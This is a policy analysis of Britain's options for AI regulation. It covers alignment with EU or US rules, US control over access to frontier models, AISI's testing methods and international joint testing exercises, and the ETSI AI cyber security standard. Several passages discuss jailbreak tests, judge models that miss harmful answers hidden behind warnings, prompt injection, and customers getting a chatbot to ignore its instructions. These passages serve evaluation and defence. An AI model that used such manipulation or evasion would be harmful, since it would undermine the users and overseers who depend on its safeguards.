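Repeating GovAI's count for releases after August 2026 would be the best test of the case for aligning with the EU. If developers began to hold models back from the EU and credibly blamed the AI Act, Britain would have a strong reason not to copy the provisions responsible. The case would also weaken if few British AI companies turned out to sell in the EU, or if the Commission kept rejecting British test reports after Britain had adopted the same requirements.

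### The case for staying close to the US

The US government can do more harm than any European regulator to a British hospital or bank that relies on an American model, because it can cut off access. Supporters of alignment with the US therefore argue that good relations with that country should be Britain's first priority. Just Security, an American law and policy publication, accepts that the 2025 technology deal with the US could help Britain keep access to American frontier developers, but calls the deal an "unnecessary and premature capitulation" by a country that had been negotiating from relative strength.

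It isn't obvious which American rules Britain would follow, because Congress has passed no frontier safety law. Britain could copy California's SB 53, which would be familiar to American developers. But Trump has ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so copying one might annoy the administration officials whose goodwill Britain wants. Britain could instead align with the administration's preferences, which would mostly mean legislating less.

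In *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large American technology companies, proposes a digital trade agreement with binding rules to align regulation and reduce trade barriers. The UK and US governments have already pledged to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions", according to *Delivering on the prosperity deal for digital*, a post on CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project.

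The wording of such an agreement could limit Britain's AI safety rules. Under the trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, a government may not demand a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. Regulators may still ask for it in a specific investigation. If Britain accepted the same wording and later required developers to hand over every frontier model for testing before release, a developer could argue that the requirement broke the agreement. The dispute would probably depend on whether a model's weights count as source code and whether a routine test counts as a specific investigation. British negotiators could avoid the problem by adding an exception for safety testing.

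Critics see such rules as a way to put companies beyond regulation. According to a hostile opinion piece in Byline Times (2025), the US promoted an industry wish list during Trump's first term but dropped it under Joe Biden, whose officials wanted countries to remain free to regulate in the public interest. Britain could therefore be bound by an American position that a later US government no longer held.

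### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Keir Starmer's government tried to stay close to the US through the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two countries signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

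The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* contains the full text. In it, the governments say they intend to run joint research programmes, promote exports of their chips, data centres and models, advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and deepen the partnership between AISI and its US counterpart.

The AI clauses are vaguer than those on the other technologies. For nuclear energy, the governments set a target of reviewing reactor designs within two years. They called for "harmonized" regulation for fusion and "interoperable" standards for quantum technology, but used neither word about AI. Nothing in the text requires an American developer or the US government to accept a British test or share a model.

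The governments wrote that the memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits nobody to spend money. Narayan repeated the first point in an answer to an MP that January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). Either country can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree another date. Cooperation takes place within each country's own laws, so the deal doesn't prevent Britain from passing an AI bill.

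The deal was also never certain to start, because it takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The general terms of that agreement, which the White House (2025) published, are not legally binding either. Nobody defined "substantive progress", so the US could stop cooperating at any time by saying that the trade talks were going badly.

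The US suspended talks on the Tech Prosperity Deal in mid-December 2025. The disputes concerned Britain's Digital Services Tax, food safety standards and the Online Safety Act, according to Fattahi's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood describes the revival as partial, with the tax and online safety still unresolved, and some of the promised investment has fallen through. Progress on the wider trade deal has also been uneven. By May 2026 the US had given British beef better access, but talks on steel and aluminium had stalled and the two sides had barely moved on regulatory barriers, according to BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity Deal One Year Progress Review*.

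### What Washington wants in return

The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of revenue from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from British users, so most of the money comes from American firms. The Trump administration has threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes and told Britain that the threat was "not a bluff", according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026).

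Before taking office, Burnham indicated that he would enforce technology rules more firmly than Starmer. But PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats were already assuring Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies. In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, though it apparently aims to replace it once there is a global solution rather than just scrap it.

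Several other governments have given way to the US by making formal commitments on digital policy in their tariff deals. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) calls those deals only the visible part of a wider adjustment. Britain should expect similar requests to continue whatever it decides about the tax.

Aligning with one regime can make it harder to align with another, as has happened with food. The US wants Britain to relax rules that restrict American farm products, but Britain has agreed to follow EU food rules as they change. Britain therefore has very little to offer the US on food, and the US may push harder on technology instead.

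None of these demands concerns the safety testing of frontier models, but Britain may already have made a concession on it. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, wrote that the government had dropped a bill that would have made companies hand over large models to AISI for testing, after an uproar from mostly American developers. It listed this among Britain's apparent concessions to Washington. The timing is consistent with that, but ministers have given other reasons, and the bill might have stalled anyway.

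### American control over access to models

Alignment with the US is worth most if it protects British access to frontier models. An order of 12 June 2026 suggests that it may not. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cut off every customer rather than try to separate them by nationality, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

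Lutnick cited national security, and the government and the company disagreed about the severity of a flaw in the model's safeguards. Fable 5 had been available for three days. A British company that had started to build a product on it would have lost access to the model overnight, and the Technology Prosperity Deal gave Britain no right to be consulted first.

Ten days before Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access, the White House published an executive order that lets developers voluntarily show certain models to the US government before any other organisation or country sees them.

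The threshold for which models this covers is classified, so AISI cannot know in advance which ones the Americans will see first. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where a published law gives the AI Office the power to demand access to a model.

GovAI drew a similar conclusion from the June order, writing that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than regulation to European access to frontier AI. This judgement is based on a few recent events rather than GovAI's count of 375 releases, which ended before the order. It is still plausible, because the European delays in that count mostly held up one company's product at a time, while an American order can cut off all of a model's foreign users at once.

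Aligning with the EU or following a separate course would not have prevented the June order either. Ministers have to judge whether closer ties with the US would earn Britain an exemption next time. Supporters of closer ties can fairly say that the technology deal was only partly in effect in June, so nobody has tested it properly. If the US restricts another model and treats Britain no better than countries that conceded nothing, the case for concessions on tax or online safety rules will look very weak. A written exemption for AISI, or for British hospitals and infrastructure, would be good evidence in favour of such concessions.

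### The case for a separate course

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes Britain's current approach as lighter-touch than the EU's, with the same broad goal of responsible AI.

The best argument for Britain keeping its own approach is speed. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The EU then had to pass a second law to postpone the Act's deadlines. A British regulator can rewrite its guidance in months. The MHRA can also treat a diagnostic tool differently from the way the FCA treats a trading system, and Britain stays free to accept EU documents for one purpose and American test results for another. GovAI's figures give some support to the argument about speed, because British regulators seem to have clarified a nearly identical data protection law faster than their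 EU counterparts did.

But the ability to move quickly helps only if ministers use it, and they have still not introduced the frontier bill. They responded faster to dangerous agents, proposing the Cyber Bill amendment about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, but the amendment would only let the government gather information.

The separate course may also be less independent than it sounds, because a government that avoids rules because Washington dislikes them is aligning with the US. The Centre for European Reform observed that ministers had advertised their refusal to follow the EU on AI, online safety and digital competition while they were seeking a deal with Trump. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* warned that courting American technology companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them.

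Britain's smaller market is a further problem. Companies have sometimes withheld models from the EU, which has about 450 million people, and they would lose much less by withholding one from Britain, which has 69 million. A requirement unique to Britain would therefore need to be easy to meet or clearly worth the trouble.

Ministers should reconsider the separate approach if developers start to avoid Britain because of a rule found nowhere else, or if British regulators take longer than the EU to deal with a new risk. They should also watch whether foreign regulators regularly reject British safety reports because the reports match no published requirement, which would mean that Britain's flexibility is harming British companies.

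### Aligning one measure at a time

Britain can align with different regimes on different issues. The EU Code is probably the best model for the safety framework, since it requires more than the American state laws and most large developers have already signed it. An American developer that sells in Europe could then send Britain its existing framework. American practice matters more for methods of testing dangerous capabilities, because most of the developers and their engineers are in the United States. Rules for AI in hospitals or banks can stay with the regulators who know those sectors.

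The threshold is harder to choose. If Britain used the EU's figure of 10^25 operations, its law would cover the start-up from the earlier example, with $400 million in revenue and a large model. If that company sells in the EU, it already needs EU documents, so a British duty would add little work. A similar start-up that sold only in Britain and the US would have to write a framework for the first time. Britain could exempt it with a revenue test like California's, but would then learn much less about a model that might be just as dangerous.

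If Britain combines parts of several foreign regimes, the result could be unfamiliar to companies even if they know each part. Drafters could reduce this risk by copying definitions and document formats exactly, and by running the two-way reuse test on the finished text rather than on each part.

They would also have to decide what happens when the foreign rules change. A British law that refers to the EU Code as it stood on a particular day will slowly go out of date. If the law refers to the Code as amended from time to time, EU officials can change British duties without a vote in Parliament. It would be better to copy the text and let ministers adopt each later change by regulations that Parliament can reject. British and EU rules would then differ for a few months after each amendment, and companies would need to know which version applied.

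## Sharing model tests between countries

A government can use another country's test results without changing any law. But it needs to know how the other country ran the test, because small choices by the testers can change a score by several percentage points.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI first needs access to the models. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These agreements can cover more than the finished product. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports. Testers who find a weakness during development can tell the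 developer in time to change the safeguards before launch.

The testers then decide what they want to learn and choose tasks to match. For cyber attacks, they might use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find text hidden in a purpose-built computer system. They also decide whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Its best performance is usually more informative for dangerous capabilities, since a determined attacker will keep trying. Evaluators call getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation".

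*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber tests that AISI led, in which each model tried every task ten times. The testers stopped an attempt when the model had used 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

Puzzles of this kind are easy to score, because software only has to compare the model's answer with the hidden text. Judging whether a model gave harmful help is harder. Testers often have a second model judge this and people check its decisions. They should also read the transcripts, since a missing file on the test computer can cause a model to fail a task.

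The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some principles that AISI and its foreign partners have agreed for reporting model tests. Evaluators should describe each test separately, explain their methods, estimate the uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Somebody else should, in principle, be able to repeat the test.

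The developer sees the findings and can act on them. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature published by The Indian Express, an AISI researcher said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies and publishes some of its research, but the public does not get a full list of tests. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

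Foreign governments can at least use what AISI publishes. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters.

### Inspect, the shared software

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it released in 2024 for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls what happens to each task, from sending a single prompt to running an agent that can use tools over many steps. The scorer determines whether the result counts as a success. Inspect can also run an agent's commands inside an isolated computer environment, and it keeps a detailed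 log of each attempt.

Companies' models use different formats for messages and requests to use tools. Inspect translates these into standard ones, so an institute can write a test once and run it on models from several developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes use the software, as do independent evaluators in the US and elsewhere, and that it could become the industry standard if the UK government keeps supporting it.

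Two institutes can run the same Inspect test on the same model and still get different scores. Inspect records the settings, but testers choose most of them. One institute might let a model write at length before answering while another cuts it off, or they might use different judges to grade the answers. The main benefit of common software is that each institute can read the other's code and logs, which makes it much easier to find the cause of a difference.

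### The international network

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments said they aimed to share evaluation results with other countries "where relevant", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. A year later they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took the role of Network Coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

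The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, which is a serious gap for the UK because it is worried about Chinese open-weight models.

Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers objectives, comparability, elicitation, and how to run tests and keep logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its section on comparability covers both how testers get answers from a model and how they score them. The guidance is advice, so no member has to accept another's results just because the evaluator followed it.

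### What the joint exercises found

Much of the evidence behind this advice comes from three joint exercises. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test models, not whether the models they used were safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for cyber |
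| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyber, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking | 156 per language on fraud and leaks; 119 on cyber |

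The first exercise gave the clearest example of a misleading score. On a set of school maths problems, the US institute found that Llama answered 96.4% correctly, the UK 94.8% and Singapore only 89.9%. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains how they traced the gap. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical. When the institutes exchanged code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different rules for picking the final answer out of the text. After Singapore corrected its test, the same model scored 96.2%.

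A reading test produced a larger gap that debugging could not fix. The test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The US institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3, on a measure that combines how many of the right answers a model finds with how much of what it says is right. The US institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions. Singapore and the UK gave basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. These are all reasonable ways to test a model, so a regulator who saw only one score would have a poor idea of the range.

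Language and local law add further differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the second exercise, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English. The weakest category was protection against jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

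The judge model's ratings differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often the response opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, but the judge model rated it acceptable. A country that relied on automatic scoring of Japanese responses could therefore believe a model was considerably safer than it was.

One prompt in that exercise concerned copyright in *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation there. The poem is still in copyright in Britain, where protection lasts 70 years after the author's death. A British and a Canadian institute could therefore agree on what the model did and both be correct in giving it opposite marks.

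The third exercise tested agents. In the fraud and data-leak tests, the two models passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. An agent could fail by causing harm, by refusing an innocent request, or by being unable to complete one, so the second agent's 77% failure rate does not measure how often it caused harm. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. A regulator would need separate figures for each kind of failure.

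The judges were less reliable with agents as well. They disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, compared with at most 18.9% in any language in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Sometimes an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human annotators failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

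In the cyber tests, the choice of tasks affected the success rate more than any setting did. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced one model's performance but left the other's largely unchanged. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because the second model had other settings that limited its randomness. If so, giving two models the same temperature may not test them under the same conditions.

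The institutes also found technical faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were, which is a worse error in a test of dangerous capabilities than making them look more capable.

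Write-ups of test results can also contain errors. The AISI summary names Model F as the model whose performance fell at higher temperatures, but the full report names Model E. The full report is probably right, because its detailed results and its explanation both point to Model E. Anyone who reuses a published result should check it against the full report where there is one, and preferably against the logs.

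The models in all three exercises are now old, so their scores are of little use to a regulator today. The lessons about method should last longer, though some will not. For example, doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes in the cyber tests, but AISI warns that more capable models may use the extra tokens better.

### When two institutes get different scores

Suppose that two institutes test the same model, each on 100 tasks drawn independently from the same large pool. The model succeeds on 30 tasks at the first institute and 40 at the second. Before looking for a cause, they should ask how large a gap chance alone could produce. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the exercise with new tasks, is:

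√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = √0.0045 ≈ 0.067

The standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Two institutes with identical methods would see a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The 95% range for the true difference is about −3 to 23 points, so the results are consistent with either no difference or a large one. With the same success rates, each institute would need about 173 tasks for a 10-point gap to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

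The answer changes if both institutes used the same 100 tasks. The model might have solved 30 tasks at the first institute, and the same 30 plus another 10 at the second. If chance alone decided which institute recorded each of those 10 extra successes, all 10 would fall at the same institute only about once in 500 times, so the institutes would have good reason to look for a difference in method. They can do this calculation only if they exchange the result for each task, because the totals of 30 and 40 don't show which tasks the model solved at each institute.

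If a model attempts each of 100 tasks ten times, the 1,000 results are not independent, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. The cyber teams handled this with HiBayES, statistical software from AISI that accounts for which attempts belong to the same task. Repetition is still useful because a single attempt can mislead. On one set of 79 cyber tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 57%.

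If the gap is too large for chance, the institutes should compare the following settings before they draw any conclusion about the model:

- the exact version of the model, including any compression, and the service that hosts it
- which of the developer's safeguards were switched on
- the version and language of the tasks
- the instructions, including any worked examples
- temperature and other settings that control randomness
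- the limit on tokens
- the number of attempts, and whether one success in ten counts as a success
- the agent's tools and any faults in the test computer
- the rules for picking the answer out of the model's text
- the judge model, its instructions and the guidance for human annotators

Most of these settings can go in a one-page form attached to every result. This improvement would take little work, and the institutes could agree on it without deciding what score is safe enough.

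### AISI's agreements with other countries

AISI's closest foreign partner has been its US counterpart. The two governments agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together. Later that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results. The American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also wrote the version of one set of cyber tasks used in the network's third exercise, although the US was not listed as a participant.

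In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the purpose was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it launched on 1 September. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. However, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

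Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

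AISI has worked with the EU AI Office through the network. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise. This is useful for Britain because the AI Office enforces the EU's rules on frontier models. Its staff have now run tests alongside AISI, which should make a British report easier for them to understand but doesn't oblige them to accept one.

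Other agreements are broader and less specific about tests. A memorandum with Australia, signed in Canberra in May 2026, covers information on frontier capabilities, joint work on best practice and possible staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Singapore agreed in 2023 to develop evaluation tools with AISI. Kendall said in April 2026 that Britain would also work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, and insisted that this would not weaken its relationship with the US.

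### What a British result counts for abroad

None of the five binding foreign regimes for frontier developers gives an AISI result automatic legal weight. The EU comes closest, because the AI Office can choose to recognise AISI's work under the EU Code.

Britain does not give the results much legal force either. Narayan told an MP in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. A foreign regulator that treated AISI's findings as decisive would therefore give them more weight than Britain does.

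The joint exercises are even less useful to regulators. In the second exercise the institutes named the two models but did not say which scores belonged to which, and in the third they did not name the models. This was sensible for research into methods and may have made members more willing to take part, but it means that no authority could use the scores to decide about a particular product. To support such decisions, the institutes would have to name the exact model version and agree who could rely on the result.

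### Voluntary access and secret results

The September dispute supports the objection that shared testing depends on goodwill. AISI can't share results for a model it hasn't been able to test, and either the developer or the US government can block its access. A statutory power to demand models would help against a reluctant developer, but less against the US government. If the US forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to hand over, the company could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

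However, AISI and its partners do not need anybody's permission to test open-weight models. All the models the network is known to have tested in its first two exercises were open-weight, as were both models in the cyber tests. The institutes could therefore start by sharing usable results on Chinese open-weight models. This would not help with the most capable closed models, where early access matters most.

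For those, Britain could ask the US to send its own test results with each model it clears for sharing. AISI would still receive the model late, but it could skip some routine tests. The US could also gain from this, since AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart.

The second objection is that the most important results are too secret to reuse. Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain the purpose and methods of a test but hold back dangerous material, such as tasks on biological weapons. Keeping tasks secret also protects the test, because a developer could train a model on published tasks and make the model's score meaningless.

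This works better for publication than for trust between regulators. In the maths test, the institutes found the cause of the gap only because they exchanged code and logs. A partner that received just a description of the method would probably have missed it. For sensitive tests, institutes could let a few cleared staff read each other's logs on secure premises. Alternatively, each could run its own secret tasks on the same model and compare conclusions, though someone would still have to look at the logs if the conclusions disagreed.

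### Britain's offer to other countries

On 30 November 2026 Burnham said he was opening up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, to help make frontier models safe. In its announcement, the Prime Minister's Office did not say which countries can use the offer, who will pay, or whether AISI will train foreign testers, run tests for other countries or share existing results. It also asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

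AISI can teach foreign officials to use Inspect, review their test designs and run joint tests on open-weight models without asking a developer for permission. Sharing results from unreleased models is harder, because AISI receives those models under private agreements and may need the company's consent to pass anything on. After September, it may also need the US government's consent.

Staff time is another limit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement does not give AISI's share. If many governments accept the offer, AISI will have to choose between helping them and testing new models itself. It could reduce that pressure by training a few institutes thoroughly and dividing the work with them.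 The network divided the work in its cyber tests, where three members ran the models and others analysed the transcripts.

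## Turning a UK code of practice into an international standard

A company abroad can follow a published standard without taking up any of AISI's time. One British code, on protecting AI systems from cyber attack, has already become a European standard. The process took just over ten months and left the code's requirements almost unchanged. In the EU, however, the standard lacks the legal effect that many people assume European standards have.

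### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It covers attacks that ordinary software rarely faces, such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

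The government planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, whose members include companies, universities and governments from more than 60 countries. In a summer 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The code built on guidelines from the NCSC that 19 international partners had endorsed in 2023, so foreign officials already knew some of the content.

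ETSI first turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, which it completed on 15 April 2025, 74 days after the code was published. A specification needs approval only from the ETSI committee that works on the subject. The next step was a European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies had to approve by vote.

Under the rules in ETSI's *Standards making process*, at least four members must propose a standard. Each national body then consults people in its own country and casts a single weighted vote, and the draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour. If technical comments lead to changes, the countries vote again. Voting on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it on the closing day, so it evidently needed no second vote.

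### What changed on the way

The specification kept the 13 principles and their provisions almost word for word. Most of the changes make the text easier to use outside Britain. For example, it replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers" and removed references to British guidance. It also linked its terms to those in the EU AI Act, under which a developer as defined in the specification can be a "provider".

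The European standard makes 21 outside documents optional, a later change that matters more for compliance. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the text of the specification, lists them as "necessary" for applying it. They include a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and guides from Google, Amazon and Cisco. A company can now comply without working out what a competitor's framework requires of it.

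The UK government promised to update its code to match ETSI's text. The two are similar enough that a British company that followed the original code should have very little to redo.

### Which countries must adopt it

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the published text of the European standard, gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This requirement applies to the 30 countries of the European Economic Area and to others, including Britain, whose standards bodies take part in ETSI's process. Estonia adopted the standard on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia followed in early 2026.

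A country adopts the text when its standards body lists it as a national standard, but this doesn't oblige any company to follow it. Under the process, the British Standards Institution (BSI) may not publish a conflicting standard of its own, although Parliament could still pass a different law.

### What the standard requires

The standard divides the life of an AI system into five phases and contains 72 provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one "shall", which marks something a company must do if it claims to comply. The other 23 only make recommendations.

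| Phase | Provisions | With a requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 18 | Train staff, analyse threats, limit the system's permissions |
| Development | 31 | 22 | Keep an inventory, record where public training data came from, test before release |
| Deployment | 5 | 4 | Tell users how the system uses their data and how it may fail |
| Maintenance | 8 | 3 | Supply security updates, log what the system and its users do |
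| End of life | 2 | 2 | Delete data and configuration details securely |

Some important safeguards are recommended but not required of companies, including the use of independent security testers and most of the provisions on human oversight.

Suppose a British furniture shop uses an American developer's model to run a chatbot on its website that answers questions about deliveries. The shop is a "system operator" under the standard because it deploys the model. If it adapted the model, it would count as a developer too.

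Provision 5.1.2-6 requires the shop to give the chatbot only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks. To tell a customer when a sofa will arrive, the chatbot needs to read that customer's delivery date, but not to see other people's addresses, change orders or issue refunds. It is safer to set these limits in the order database than in the chatbot's instructions, because a customer might get the model to ignore its instructions. A tester could then ask the chatbot for a neighbour's order and check that the database blocks the request. The list of permissions, the risk assessment and the test result would be useful evidence for a foreign customer or regulator. If the shop later lets the chatbot issue refunds, it must assess the risks again.

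Provision 5.2.3-4 requires the shop to tell users, in an accessible way, before it updates the model. A notice in the chat window would probably do, since the provision sets no wording or notice period. But the shop can't warn users if the developer changes the model without telling it. The standard requires developers to notify operators of security updates, but it only recommends that they help operators evaluate other changes, for instance by offering early access or a fixed version of the model. The shop's contract with the American company should therefore require advance notice of changes.

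The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* offers practical solutions but allows companies to meet the provisions in other ways. This makes the standard easier to adopt in different countries but makes evidence harder to compare, because two companies can comply with the same provision and produce quite different documents.

### Why a European standard may have no special legal effect

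EU product laws usually set broad objectives and leave the technical detail to standards, as DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) explains. Only a harmonised standard gives a company legal protection, because the authorities presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements it covers. Otherwise, the company has to show that it meets each requirement.

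A standard becomes harmonised through a separate process. The European Commission formally asks a European standards body to write it, national bodies approve it, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. EN 304 223 did not go through this process, because ETSI's members proposed it themselves. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), therefore lists "None" under "Directives or regulations".

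ETSI writes harmonised standards on subjects other than AI. On 3 February 2025, three days after the British code came out, *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked ETSI, CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) states that EN 304 223's status as a European standard lowers compliance costs and aligns it with EU legislation, including the AI Act. This is partly fair. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning, and a supplier could include the records it keeps under EN 304 223 in the file it prepares for the authorities. ETSI has also published a mapping between the standard and the Act. But following the standard does not give a supplier a presumption of compliance with the Act, so it is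 wrong to advertise the standard as proof of compliance.

Catalogues can add to the confusion. One commercial entry for the earlier specification lists its current stage as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)" but its status as "Not Published". The Official Journal itself is the only safe place to check whether a specification has been cited.

### Britain's influence over the AI Act standards

BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. These European standards bodies cover most subjects outside telecommunications, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the standards for the AI Act. Through BSI, British experts can help draft these standards and argue for British methods.

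National standards bodies from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), such as the UK's, can't vote on the most important decisions about standards requested by the European Commission. Since 9 July 2023, EU law has allowed only EEA bodies to decide whether to accept a Commission request, according to CEN and CENELEC (2023). The law also lets only these bodies adopt the requested standards. Other bodies can take part, but the law aims to stop them from blocking a text that EEA bodies support.

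BSI can therefore vote on a standard like EN 304 223, which has no special legal effect in the EU, but not on standards that will have such an effect. Once CEN publishes a European standard, all CEN members must adopt it nationally, as *How are standards drafted*, by the small-business group SBS, explains. BSI may therefore have to publish AI Act standards as British standards without having voted on them.

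Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023) at ECIPE, a think tank that supports open trade, say the EU changed the rules mainly because it believed the old process favoured multinationals from outside the EU. They argue that the attempt to gain more control could damage a system that works well. BSI lost its vote because of the change.

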